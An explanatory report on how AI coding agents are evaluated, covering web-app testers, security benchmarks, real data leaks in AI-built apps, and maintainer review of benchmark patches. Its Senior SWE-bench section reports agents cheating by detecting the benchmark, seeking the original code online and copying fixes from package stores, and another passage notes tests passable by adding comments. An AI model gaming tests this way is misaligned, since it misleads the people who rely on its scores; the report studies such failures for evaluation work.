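All these scores come from AI agents that use a browser, and an agent can fail to find a menu or misread a date picker. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebCraftBench* that a failed check may mean either that the app lacks the feature or that the agent could not use it. If agents often fail to use features that work, the benchmarks underrate working apps.

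Three of the teams compared their automated tester with people.

| Tester | Compared on | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| WebRISE | 300 interactions | 84% |
| Vibe Code Bench, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Steps in 18 apps | 86.4% |
| Vibe Code Bench, with GPT-5.2 | Steps in 18 apps | 36.1% |
| ViBench | 1,082 steps | 99% |

People do not always agree with each other either. Two reviewers of the same interactions agreed 88% of the time in *WebRISE*, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 88.6% to 93.6% of steps in the study by Tran and colleagues. The better testers come close to that. (The WebRISE team also reports a chance-corrected agreement, Cohen's kappa, of 0.74. With 84% agreement on pass-or-fail verdicts, kappa cannot exceed about 0.69, so the plain percentage is safer.)

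GPT-5.2 is the exception, since its verdicts agreed with people's only about 36% of the time. Yet it was among the best models at building the apps, so a model that builds well may still test badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as testers as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the official one. The objection therefore holds against any score whose tester nobody has compared with people, but not against the March results, which used Sonnet 4.5.

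Even a fairly accurate tester can distort a strict score, because its errors compound over a workflow as an agent's do over a long task. Suppose an app works perfectly, each workflow has 11 steps, and the tester wrongly fails 5% of steps at random. If every step must pass, the app would score only about 57% (0.95^11). The older rule allowed one failed step in 11, which would have raised the score to about 90%. With a 1% error rate, the strict score would also be about 90%. Real errors are not random, since a tester that cannot use a particular date picker will fail wherever it appears, but the calculation shows why a stricter pass mark needs a more accurate tester.

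Vals AI made both changes at once. A second AI judge now reviews each failed check against the screenshots and the record of the agent's actions. The failure counts only if that evidence supports it. This should remove many of the tester's mistakes, but the judge reviews only failures, so it cannot catch broken features that the tester passed.

*WebCraftBench* instead adds a counter to every statement in an app's JavaScript to measure how much of the code the agent has run. If three actions in a row reach no new code, another AI model reads the code that hasn't run and suggests what to try next. This makes the agent less likely to miss existing features and lets the researchers see how thoroughly it has explored the app. Grading happens afterwards, based on the recorded evidence.

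Random error in the official tester's grades is too small to explain a gap of 42.7 points, but it could easily change the order of adjacent entries on the leaderboard. When Tran and colleagues had the tester grade the same 18 apps five times, the standard errors of the resulting averages were between one and three points.

### What scores for appearance measure well

Some evaluations set out to measure looks, which are much of the job for a brochure or portfolio site. Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025), in *UI-Bench*, had ten commercial tools build a site for each of 30 client briefs. They invited 194 people with professional experience of interfaces, most of them designers or developers, to compare the sites in pairs. The experts did not know which tool had made each site, had to view each page in full, and answered one question: "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?"

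After 4,075 comparisons, the tool Orchids had won 67.5% of its matchups and Replit, in last place, 38.9%. This is good evidence about professional taste, because the experts judged blind and the sites appeared on random sides. Jung and colleagues state that they measured only visual craft and not loading speed, accessibility or code quality, even though the question sounds like a test of production-grade work. They also allowed each tool two attempts per brief, and up to two repairs per attempt if the page would not display, so the experts saw the first version that worked well enough to show.

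The tools probably share some underlying models, and Jung and colleagues suspect that the differences come partly from templates and image libraries. If so, a site's attractive appearance may reflect the tool's templates more than the ability of the model that wrote the code.

*WebCoderBench* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines 24 measures for 1,572 real requests. Four of the six visual measures, including layout consistency and colour harmony, come from screenshots. An AI judge checks whether a page has the requested functions by comparing its code with a checklist. Nobody clicks anything, so a feature behind a broken button can still earn credit. *WebCraftBench*, which has the same lead author, later criticised this weakness. The method catches problems that clicking through an app would often miss, such as repeated code or poor support for disabled users, and it can cover far more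 requests than a browser agent could at the same cost.

In research on generated websites, tests based on a rendered page are easy to run in large numbers but bias the field towards pages that merely look correct, according to the survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026). Two later projects have changed how they report results. *WebWorld* (2026) gives the share of functional tests passed beside the total score, so that readers do not mistake a prettier page for a more capable one. *WebViSE* (2026) leaves out WebGen-Bench's appearance score because a single screenshot cannot show scrolling, hovering or animation, which are also part of how a page looks.

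Public voting is a stronger check than looking at an app but a weaker one than testing it. Willison describes *WebDev Arena* as working like Arena's chat voting, but with two running apps side by side. Voters can click on things, so a model may lose a vote because of a dead button, but they don't have to try the shopping cart. Arena's style control doesn't test whether the cart works either.

Votes are most useful where a request is too vague to test. Of the 369 real requests in *WebCraftBench*, 63.4% were not fully specified, and someone who asks for "a fun page about space" is the best judge of whether the result is fun. Votes also rank models much as more thorough testing does. For 17 models, the ranking in *WebCraftBench* had a correlation of 0.890 with the votes on Code Arena, the current version of the site. Some of that agreement comes from the design of *WebCraftBench*, which scores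 beauty and ease of use as well as function and aims to match human preferences. Ranking 17 models of very different ability is also easier than separating two good ones. And because a ranking only compares models with each other, the top model's apps may still have faults such as shopping carts with wrong totals.

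## Security holes in apps built from prompts

A careful viewer can notice when a shopping cart shows the wrong total, but usually can't notice a security hole, because an insecure app behaves like a secure one until someone attacks it. Functional tests check that software works as intended, while security tests check that nobody can make it do something it shouldn't.

Suppose the imagined theatre keeps all its bookings in one database table. The "My bookings" page requests the logged-in customer's bookings from the database and displays them. But the page runs on the customer's own computer, where a technically skilled person can change the request, so the page cannot protect other people's bookings. The database needs its own rule to return a booking only to the account it belongs to. This is called row-level security because the rule applies to each row of the table.

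| Request | Result with the rule | Result without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A customer opens "My bookings" | The customer's own bookings | The customer's own bookings |
| A customer asks for every booking | The customer's own bookings | Everyone's bookings |
| A stranger who has not logged in asks for every booking | Nothing | Everyone's bookings |

Presenters and honest customers make only the request in the top row, so the site could run for months before anyone discovered that the rule was missing.

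### Apps made with Lovable

Lovable, a Swedish company, lets people without technical training create websites and apps by describing them. In early 2025, it connected its customers' apps to an outside database service called Supabase. One of these apps, Linkable, turned a LinkedIn profile into a personal website. On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, changed one of Linkable's requests and received the site's whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses.

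According to *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025), Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that visited 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and tried similar changes on the requests each home page made. (A CVE number identifies a publicly listed security flaw.) In 170 projects, or 10.3%, the database's rules were missing or inadequate. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys, which are passwords that let software use a service at the owner's expense.

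Palmer says Lovable first denied that Linkable had a problem, then acknowledged receiving an email about the wider flaw but never answered it. According to Albergotti (2025) in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, Lovable told users in April that a website built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it suggested a human security review for sensitive data. Later that month, Lovable introduced a security scan. Palmer found that the scan checked only whether a database had any rules, not whether they were right, so a rule that let everyone read everything could have passed. In late May, Palmer could still read Linkable's data without logging in, and could also add a record that falsely said "paid".

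Palmer published the flaw on 29 May. Lovable replied, "We're not yet where we want to be in terms of security," and promised to keep improving. It also disputes that the flaw is its own. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* records Lovable's argument that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Albergotti thinks a company could reasonably take that position, but not while promising customers that their apps are secure. Most of those customers would not have known a rule was missing.

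Palmer's employer stood to gain from the story, but another engineer independently discovered the same weakness in April and reported finding home addresses and personal debts within 47 minutes. The 10.3% is not an estimate for all Lovable apps, because the script checked only home pages, missing any holes behind a login, and showcase projects are not a random sample. Those projects were presumably more polished than most, but some still had security holes.

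The design also left little room for error. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Albergotti that apps should normally fetch data on a user's behalf instead of letting users query the database directly. Stamos said direct access can be made safe, but "the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low."

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in January 2026. It looked like a busy forum where 1.5 million agents posted, commented and voted. Karpathy, who had told Patel that demos did not impress him, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Moltbook's founder said AI had written all of the code.

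The security company Wiz found within minutes that the site's database had no row-level security. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone could read and change the whole database. It contained 35,000 email addresses, 4,060 private conversations, and API keys for all 1.5 million agents. Each key was enough to take over an account. Some of the conversations included keys for other companies' services. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the fault separately.

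The database also showed that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Nothing prevented one person from registering huge numbers of agents or writing posts under an agent's name. Wiz concluded that the network was largely people operating fleets of bots. The ratio does not show how many posts people wrote themselves, and visitors could not tell either.

Moltbook responded much faster than Lovable. Wiz contacted its maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the team closed the last known hole at 01:00 the next day, after four rounds of repairs. After the first two rounds, Wiz could still edit other people's posts, and after the third it found another 29,631 exposed email addresses. Visitors would have seen no difference after any of these repairs, so the team relied on Wiz to keep attacking the site. Moltbook had an easier job because it had only one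 database to fix, while the Lovable flaw affected 170 projects with different owners.

Neither case shows how common such holes are, and they are hard to count because some apps are public on purpose. In May 2026, the security firm Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. About 5,000, or 1.3%, contained sensitive company data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) confirmed several, including one that showed a Brazilian bank's internal finances. But Replit's chief executive pointed out that many people want their apps to be public, and Base44 said the owners of two of the supposedly exposed apps had chosen to make them public.

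### Testing function and security on the same code

Researchers can measure the gap between working and secure programs by running two sets of hidden tests on the same program. *BaxBench* (2025) has 28 scenarios, each for an application's back end, the part that runs on a server and handles the data. Models build these in various programming languages and frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. After the functional tests, the benchmark runs attacks written by security experts. A solution must also work to count as secure, because a program that does nothing is hard to attack. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the attacks succeeded on around half of the correct programs from the original models.

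The SusVibes benchmark tests agents on changes to large existing projects. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected security flaws that programmers had introduced into public Python projects and later repaired. They returned each project to its state before the repair and deleted the affected feature. They then asked the agent to write that feature, describing what it should do without mentioning the flaw.

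Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the original flawed code passed all the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed both. Tasks had an average of 67 functional tests. The researchers also checked by hand that the security tests would accept any safe solution, and rewrote those that accepted only one particular repair.

Claude 4 Sonnet, running in an agent program called SWE-agent, produced the most working solutions. It solved 57.0% of the 186 tasks, but only 11.8% with secure code, so about four in five of its working solutions had a security hole. In one task, it wrote the function that checks passwords for Django, a popular web framework. The function accepted the right passwords and rejected the wrong ones, so someone trying the login page would have seen nothing wrong. But it responded measurably faster for some accounts than for others, and an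 attacker could have used the difference to work out which usernames existed.

Zhao and colleagues chose features where security is easy to get wrong, and human programmers had got every one of them wrong the first time. The low score therefore does not mean that four in five of all AI-written features are insecure.

### Telling the model to be secure

The 11.8% figure already reflects the obvious remedy of asking for secure code, because the prompt included a general reminder about security. Zhao and colleagues also tried two stronger versions of this request with the same model. In one, the agent first chose the likely types of flaw from a list. In the other, the researchers told it which type to avoid.

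| Instruction | Solutions that work | Solutions that work and are secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent identifies the risks first | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the type of flaw | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Both versions made the code slightly safer but broke some features that had worked. When the agent chose the risks itself, it picked about seven types of risk per task and still often missed the relevant one. Even telling the agent the right type helped little, so overlooking security only partly explained this model's unsafe code.

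A more recent test on BaxBench found a larger effect. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compared requests without a reminder to requests with a detailed one, written to match the attacks in the benchmark. Each run covered all 28 scenarios. FastAPI and Flask are Python frameworks.

| Set-up | No reminder: work | No reminder: work and are secure | Detailed reminder: work | Detailed reminder: work and are secure |
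|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request, FastAPI | 26 | 17 | 27 | 23 |
| Agent, FastAPI | 23 | 16 | 22 | 20 |
| Agent, Flask | 24 | 18 | 18 | 15 |

The share of working apps that were secure rose in all three set-ups, from 65% to 85% in the first. In the Flask run, however, so many apps stopped working that the number of working, secure ones fell from 18 to 15. Each run had only 28 apps, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Some security tests also failed to finish, and at least six of the 23 apps counted as secure in the top row had not completed all of them. Above all, few customers could write such a reminder, because it requires knowing in advance what an attacker will try.

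### Results from 2026

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI-written code, runs a larger version of SusVibes on new models. It tells the agents to follow good security practice but doesn't tell them that a flaw is involved. The three earlier results here come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the two September results come from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

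| Model and agent program | Tested (2026) | Work | Work and are secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | March | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, Cursor | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

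Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 solved the same share of tasks in the same program, but GPT-5.5 produced secure solutions more than twice as often. Functional tests alone would have shown no difference. Security has since improved faster than functionality, but most of Fable 5.1's working solutions were still insecure.

Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions for $672, and 67 were secure. Haynes points out that nobody can tell which ones are safe without checking them all. At $100 an hour, reviewing all 156 would cost $7,800, assuming each takes half an hour. A reviewer could also easily miss a flaw as subtle as the one in the password function.

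The repairs are public, so a model may have memorised them during training. Endor Labs counts a solution as a failure if it finds that the model recalled or looked up the repair. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports that this rule lowered the share of all tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved securely from 46.4% to 32.4%, but Fable 5.1's share only from 41.3% to 37.4%. The lower figures may be slightly too low, since a model that remembered a repair might have been able to work it out anyway.

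Endor Labs benefits commercially when AI code looks unsafe, but researchers elsewhere report similar gaps. Kadam tested thirteen current models on several benchmarks and found that more capable models generally wrote more secure code. Even so, the leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten SusVibes tasks.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The researchers asked for the code surrounding each of 150 real flaws at three scales: a function, a whole file, and a large part of a project. The requests never mentioned security. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, but even the best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote working, secure code for only 25.1% of the tasks. The researchers favoured the hardest flaws in their main source, which helps explain the low figure. The models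 almost never secured code when safety depended on a policy that the request left out. The theatre's rule about who can see a booking is such a policy, and a customer might think it too obvious to mention.

Wu and colleagues also found that some existing security tests examined the program's text rather than its behaviour, so an agent could sometimes pass them by adding the right comments to the code. The researchers replaced these tests with attacks on the running program. To check the new tests, they pasted the repair into the flawed code as comments, which change nothing when the program runs, and confirmed that the code still failed.

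A clean result from an automated scanner can also make an app look better than it is. In Kadam's comparison, techniques meant to improve security often reduced the number of scanner warnings, but much less often increased the share of programs that were both working and secure.

### Whether people notice

In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, people who programmed with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The experiment, which Kadam cites among the early evidence on AI and security, is too old to show how large the effect is now. Better models write safer code, but vibe coders read much less of it than people who accepted an assistant's suggestions a few lines at a time.

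The evidence about vibe coders themselves is less direct. Wu and colleagues cite a survey in which 90% of people who vibe coded were satisfied with it. Satisfaction mostly reflects what users can see, so the owners of the 170 exposed Lovable projects could have been satisfied too. Palmer believed many of them did not know their data was exposed, but did not survey them.

### Human flaws and AI reviewers

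Human programmers also write insecure code, and every flaw in SusVibes began as one of their mistakes. SusVibes can't fairly compare people with AI, because Zhao and colleagues selected only features that people had got wrong. The original human code would therefore score 0% on its security tests, against Fable 5.1's 37.4%. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* cites an analysis of 470 pull requests, which are changes submitted for review, in which AI-written code had 2.74 times as many flaws as human-written code. But people may use AI for different kinds of work, so this comparison is not decisive either. A better test would give people and agents the same new requests.

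AI models can also find flaws that people miss. The design-software company Figma tested its AI code-review agents on 66 real security flaws that both human reviewers and conventional scanners had missed, and the agents caught 75.8% of them, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to Claude Mythos at finding security flaws.

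A model that is good at finding security flaws can still write insecure code. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, which measures how well models find security flaws in application code. But when Endor Labs asked it to write features, only 29.7% of its working solutions were secure. It was also far from a perfect reviewer, as its top DeepsecBench score was 35.58 on a scale that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms.

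A separate review, in which an agent looks only for flaws, may therefore catch some of what the same model missed while writing. In at least one case, a model looked for security problems without being asked. Compagna describes a task from Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, whose original code let anyone on the network read its error log. Before writing anything, Fable 5.1 read how the program checked logins and noticed that the simplest way to serve the log would bypass the check, so it required a login. No other agent on the leaderboard had done this.

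Reviewing agents still need people who can judge their warnings. At first, only 15% of the warnings from Figma's system were correct. Figma's staff raised that to 80% by going through eight weeks of code changes and labelling the false alarms by hand, which someone who cannot read code would struggle to do.

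## Code that passes tests and is refused by maintainers

Maintainers of public software projects decide which changes enter the code and have to deal with any problems they cause later. They want a pull request to work and be safe, but also to be easy to read, follow the project's conventions and leave unrelated code alone. Suppose an agent adds a student discount to the theatre's booking site by copying the pricing rule into a tenth place. Every price is right and every test passes, but a careful maintainer would send the change back.

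### How SWE-bench Verified grades a repair

Most coding benchmarks grade with tests alone. One of the best known is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as an issue, a public report of a fault or a missing feature, which a programmer later resolved with a pull request. An agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the pull request, and produces a patch, a set of changes to the code.

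The automated grader then runs two groups of hidden tests, and a patch must pass all of them. The first group came with the programmer's own repair and fails on the old code, so a patch that passes it has probably fixed the problem. The second group passed before the repair, and if it still passes, the patch has not broken the features those tests cover. "Verified" means people screened the tasks to remove tests that would reject a valid repair.

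This method is inexpensive and grades every model the same way, but it doesn't assess how the agent wrote the code. Readers may conclude from a 60% score that a model can resolve 60% of real issues. METR tested that conclusion in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a tool for running automated tests). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 tasks. Five AI models had already attempted those tasks, and 265 of their patches had passed the grader. The maintainers reviewed all 265 on GitHub, where they normally work, and decided whether to accept each patch or request changes. They also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the grader, for a total of 296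 AI patches.

METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written a patch. Among the AI patches it mixed 47 that people had written for the same issues and that the projects had really merged, or added to their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Since each project had once approved all 47, the 68% shows how much such decisions vary, and METR used it as the baseline for the models:

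adjusted acceptance rate = AI patches accepted / human patches accepted = 34% / 68% = 50%

If the maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the model scores 50%, because the same reviewers accepted human patches 68% of the time. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as refused.

After adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency, the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and would have satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. On the adjusted figures, the maintainers would have refused about four in ten of the patches that passed the tests. METR puts the share at "roughly half".

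METR calculated its error margins as if the 68% were exact, although it comes from only 47 patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points. There is therefore little doubt that the gap exists.

METR also made some choices that helped the models. It asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, deleted stray debugging files from the patches, and told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader.

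### Why the maintainers refused

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal: the patch was badly written or ignored the project's standards, it broke other code, or it didn't properly solve the problem.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | What the reviews showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Starting point for the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptances than 3.5 Sonnet, but also more patches that passed the tests without properly solving the problem |
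| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more acceptances than 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks poor code quality replaced failed tests as the obstacle |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly better code quality than Opus 4 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |

Someone comparing these models by test scores would have overestimated some differences and underestimated others. Opus 4 had nine more patches pass the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more. Sonnet 4.5 had only three more pass than Opus 4, despite a real improvement in the code. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 had almost equal test scores, although maintainers would have had noticeably more to correct in GPT-5's work.

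METR also found that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score from older models to newer ones, which would mean that the benchmark overstates progress as well as ability. But the standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. METR calls the evidence for slower growth in acceptance weak. The gap between the two measures is much more robust, at 20.6 points among the leading models and 18.3 points for scikit-learn.

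### One attempt and no feedback

METR says it is not claiming that the agents could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no reviewer feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers were therefore comparing an agent's first draft with something closer to a person's final one. METR thinks better instructions and agent programs could likely remove many of the remaining problems. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models and objects only to treating a score as the share of real work that a model can do.

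The reviews differed from normal ones in other ways. Projects usually run continuous integration, a set of automatic checks that reports formatting mistakes and failed tests on each pull request, but METR could not run these checks on old versions of the code. Because the issues were also old, a maintainer might have recognised a human patch that the project had already merged, which would have raised the human baseline and made the models look worse. The study covers part of one benchmark and one agent program, and the newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several versions old. The standards of open-source projects may also change as agents write and review more of the code.

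Giving agents the maintainers' comments and letting them try again could show whether they lacked ability or only feedback. If one comment such as "use the existing function for this" were enough for an agent to fix its patch, the first refusal would be weak evidence about its ability. The agent would probably lack more than feedback if its second version had the same faults or new ones. METR did not run this experiment, though it suggests that someone should compare how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including revisions.

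METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, gives a rough idea of how much work such patches still need. In it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from the trial in which AI had slowed experienced developers down. One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The human author had written 26 tests that the agent could not see, some with emojis made of several joined characters. Across all 18 tasks, the agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood.

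Four of the 15 passed all the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three broke formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four. The original developers took 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work may have saved about two thirds of the time even though it was not acceptable yet. METR describes these estimates as very rough.

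Many of these faults could each have been fixed with a single remark, such as METR's example, "you forgot to add documentation". But a pull request must meet every requirement at once, and all 15 fell short on at least three of the five that METR checked. Small lapses therefore compound, as errors do over a long task, so an agent that does most things right can still have a low acceptance rate.

The two studies are not directly comparable. In the 2025 study, the human patches changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample, and METR's staff did the reviewing instead of maintainers.

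### FrontierCode

Other organisations have since built benchmarks that grade patches more as a maintainer would. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Its 150 tasks come from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spent over 40 hours on each, and listed what a patch would need before they merged it. The agents receive the project's written rules on testing, formatting and style, so they have less to guess than the agents in METR's study.

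Some requirements are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse any patch that failed one. Correct behaviour is a blocker, and speed or the extent of the change can be too. The other requirements, such as readability, affect the score but would not stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of requirements it meets.

Suppose a task has three blockers worth two points each and four lesser requirements worth one point each, for a total of ten points (the weights are invented). A patch that meets every blocker and two of the lesser requirements scores 80%. A patch that meets all the lesser requirements but only two of the blockers also earns eight points, but it scores zero because the maintainer would not merge it with a blocker unmet, however good the rest was.

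FrontierCode also checks the tests that agents write by running them on the unfixed code and requiring them to fail. For example, if an agent fixes the bug that lets two customers buy the theatre's last seat, its test should fail on the old code, because a test that passes there cannot detect the bug. This check catches tests that would pass whatever the code did, but a poor test can still get through if it fails for an irrelevant reason, such as calling a function that didn't exist yet.

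Scope limits restrict which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add or alter. An AI model can also check that the changes stay within a particular part of a file. Maintainers want these limits because they have to read every changed line, and an unnecessary change in an unrelated file may break something there.

In one task, a patch behaved correctly and still failed. The task asks the agent to create a function for printing warnings and to use it for every warning in a C++ program. Some warnings have several lines, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The user sees the same text either way. But if a programmer later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The task's author had classed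 this flaw as a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

At launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led the ranking. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50 tasks, and Kimi K2.6 was the best model with publicly available weights.

| Model | Hardest 50 tasks | Hardest 100 tasks | All 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

Cognition featured the 13.4% score most prominently, but the same model scored almost four times as high on the full set. The share of patches that maintainers would merge is probably somewhat higher than 13.4%, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style.

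These agents had the projects' written rules, so not knowing the rules cannot explain all of their failures. But they had no chance to respond to a review, so METR's question about feedback remains unanswered.

Cognition has a commercial interest in persuading customers that code quality is a hard problem and that Cognition understands it. It also keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, which prevents outsiders from judging whether the blockers are reasonable. One of its main claims, an 81% improvement on other benchmarks, is ambiguous because Lu and colleagues describe it in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer grading errors of both kinds.

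### Senior SWE-bench

Snorkel AI publishes a benchmark of 100 tasks called Senior SWE-bench. The company sells data and evaluations to AI developers, so it too has an interest in showing that models need better data. It reports two results for each model. The basic solve rate is the share of tasks on which the model's patch passes tests of its behaviour. The "tasteful" solve rate counts only patches that also satisfy AI judges, which check for needless code, departures from the project's conventions and poor design.

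Ehrenberg (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, that the difference between the two can be large. The last column follows from the other two.

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Tasteful share of working patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
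| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 ranked first of the four models on one measure and last on the other. A team that only needed a working script might reasonably have preferred it, but a maintainer would have had to send back most of its working patches.

Three weeks later, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported a tasteful solve rate of 29.5% for GPT-5.5, up from 15.9%. Snorkel AI had run each model three times instead of once, tried the leading models at every level of reasoning effort, replaced the single AI judge with a panel of two, and counted 95 tasks instead of 88. The new judges were slightly stricter, so they do not explain the rise. The extra tasks can explain only part of it, because GPT-5.5 went from 14 solved tasks to 28, and at most 12 of the 28 could have been missing from the earlier count. The rest of the rise must come from the new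 runs and settings, so the 15.9% figure underrates GPT-5.5.

In the July update, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks (34.7%), but not the same 33. All three solved the same 13 tasks, and at least one solved 55. At least one model could therefore produce an acceptable patch for most of the tasks, but no single model did so reliably.

By early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 39.3%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 36.8%, according to Snorkel AI's *Coding benchmarks for real-world software engineering*. With fewer than 100 tasks, the 2.5-point difference could easily be chance.

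The set of tasks changed because some agents had found ways to cheat. The tasks come from real projects, so the finished solution is often online. Ehrenberg reported in early July that Claude Fable 5 showed signs of detecting that it was taking a benchmark in 49% of its trials, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 2% for GPT-5.5. In one trial, Claude Fable 5 identified a feature from Immich, a photo-storage program, and looked for an internet connection so it could read the original code.

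Snorkel AI responded by leaving out tasks on which any agent had cheated successfully and by blocking all websites except a short list that agents legitimately need. The list includes PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and agents later copied fixes from newer package releases there and on a similar store. The copied fixes would probably also look tasteful, since a maintainer had already approved them.

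### Tests that reject good work

A hidden test can also fail a correct patch, which makes a model look worse than it is. METR checked for this by having maintainers review 31 patches that the grader had rejected. They found that the grader had rejected a valid patch on only one of the 27 issues involved. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as about 19%, but METR got similar results when it corrected for the observed rate.

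Other benchmarks have a more serious problem. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI, whose own models appear in these rankings, stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure the best models (Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). It said that the tests had design flaws and that models may have seen the tasks or their solutions during training, which is known as contamination. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. Within eight months, the best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

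OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation. OpenAI used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each one, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken in that review. OpenAI estimates overall that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

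The faults fall into four groups:

- Some tests insist on a detail that the request never mentioned, and so reject many patches that work.
- Some requests leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- A misleading request points the agent towards the wrong behaviour.
- Some tests check too little, so an incomplete patch can pass.

Only the last group favours the models. The engineers chose it as the main fault for 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it for 4.1%, so most of the broken tasks were more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work.

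Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro can raise a model's score as well as lower it, so they don't show that models are better than their scores. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, but the best model scored 80.3%. It must have passed the tests on some broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory of the published solution. The total combines errors in both directions, and the only way to separate them is to check the tasks one by one.

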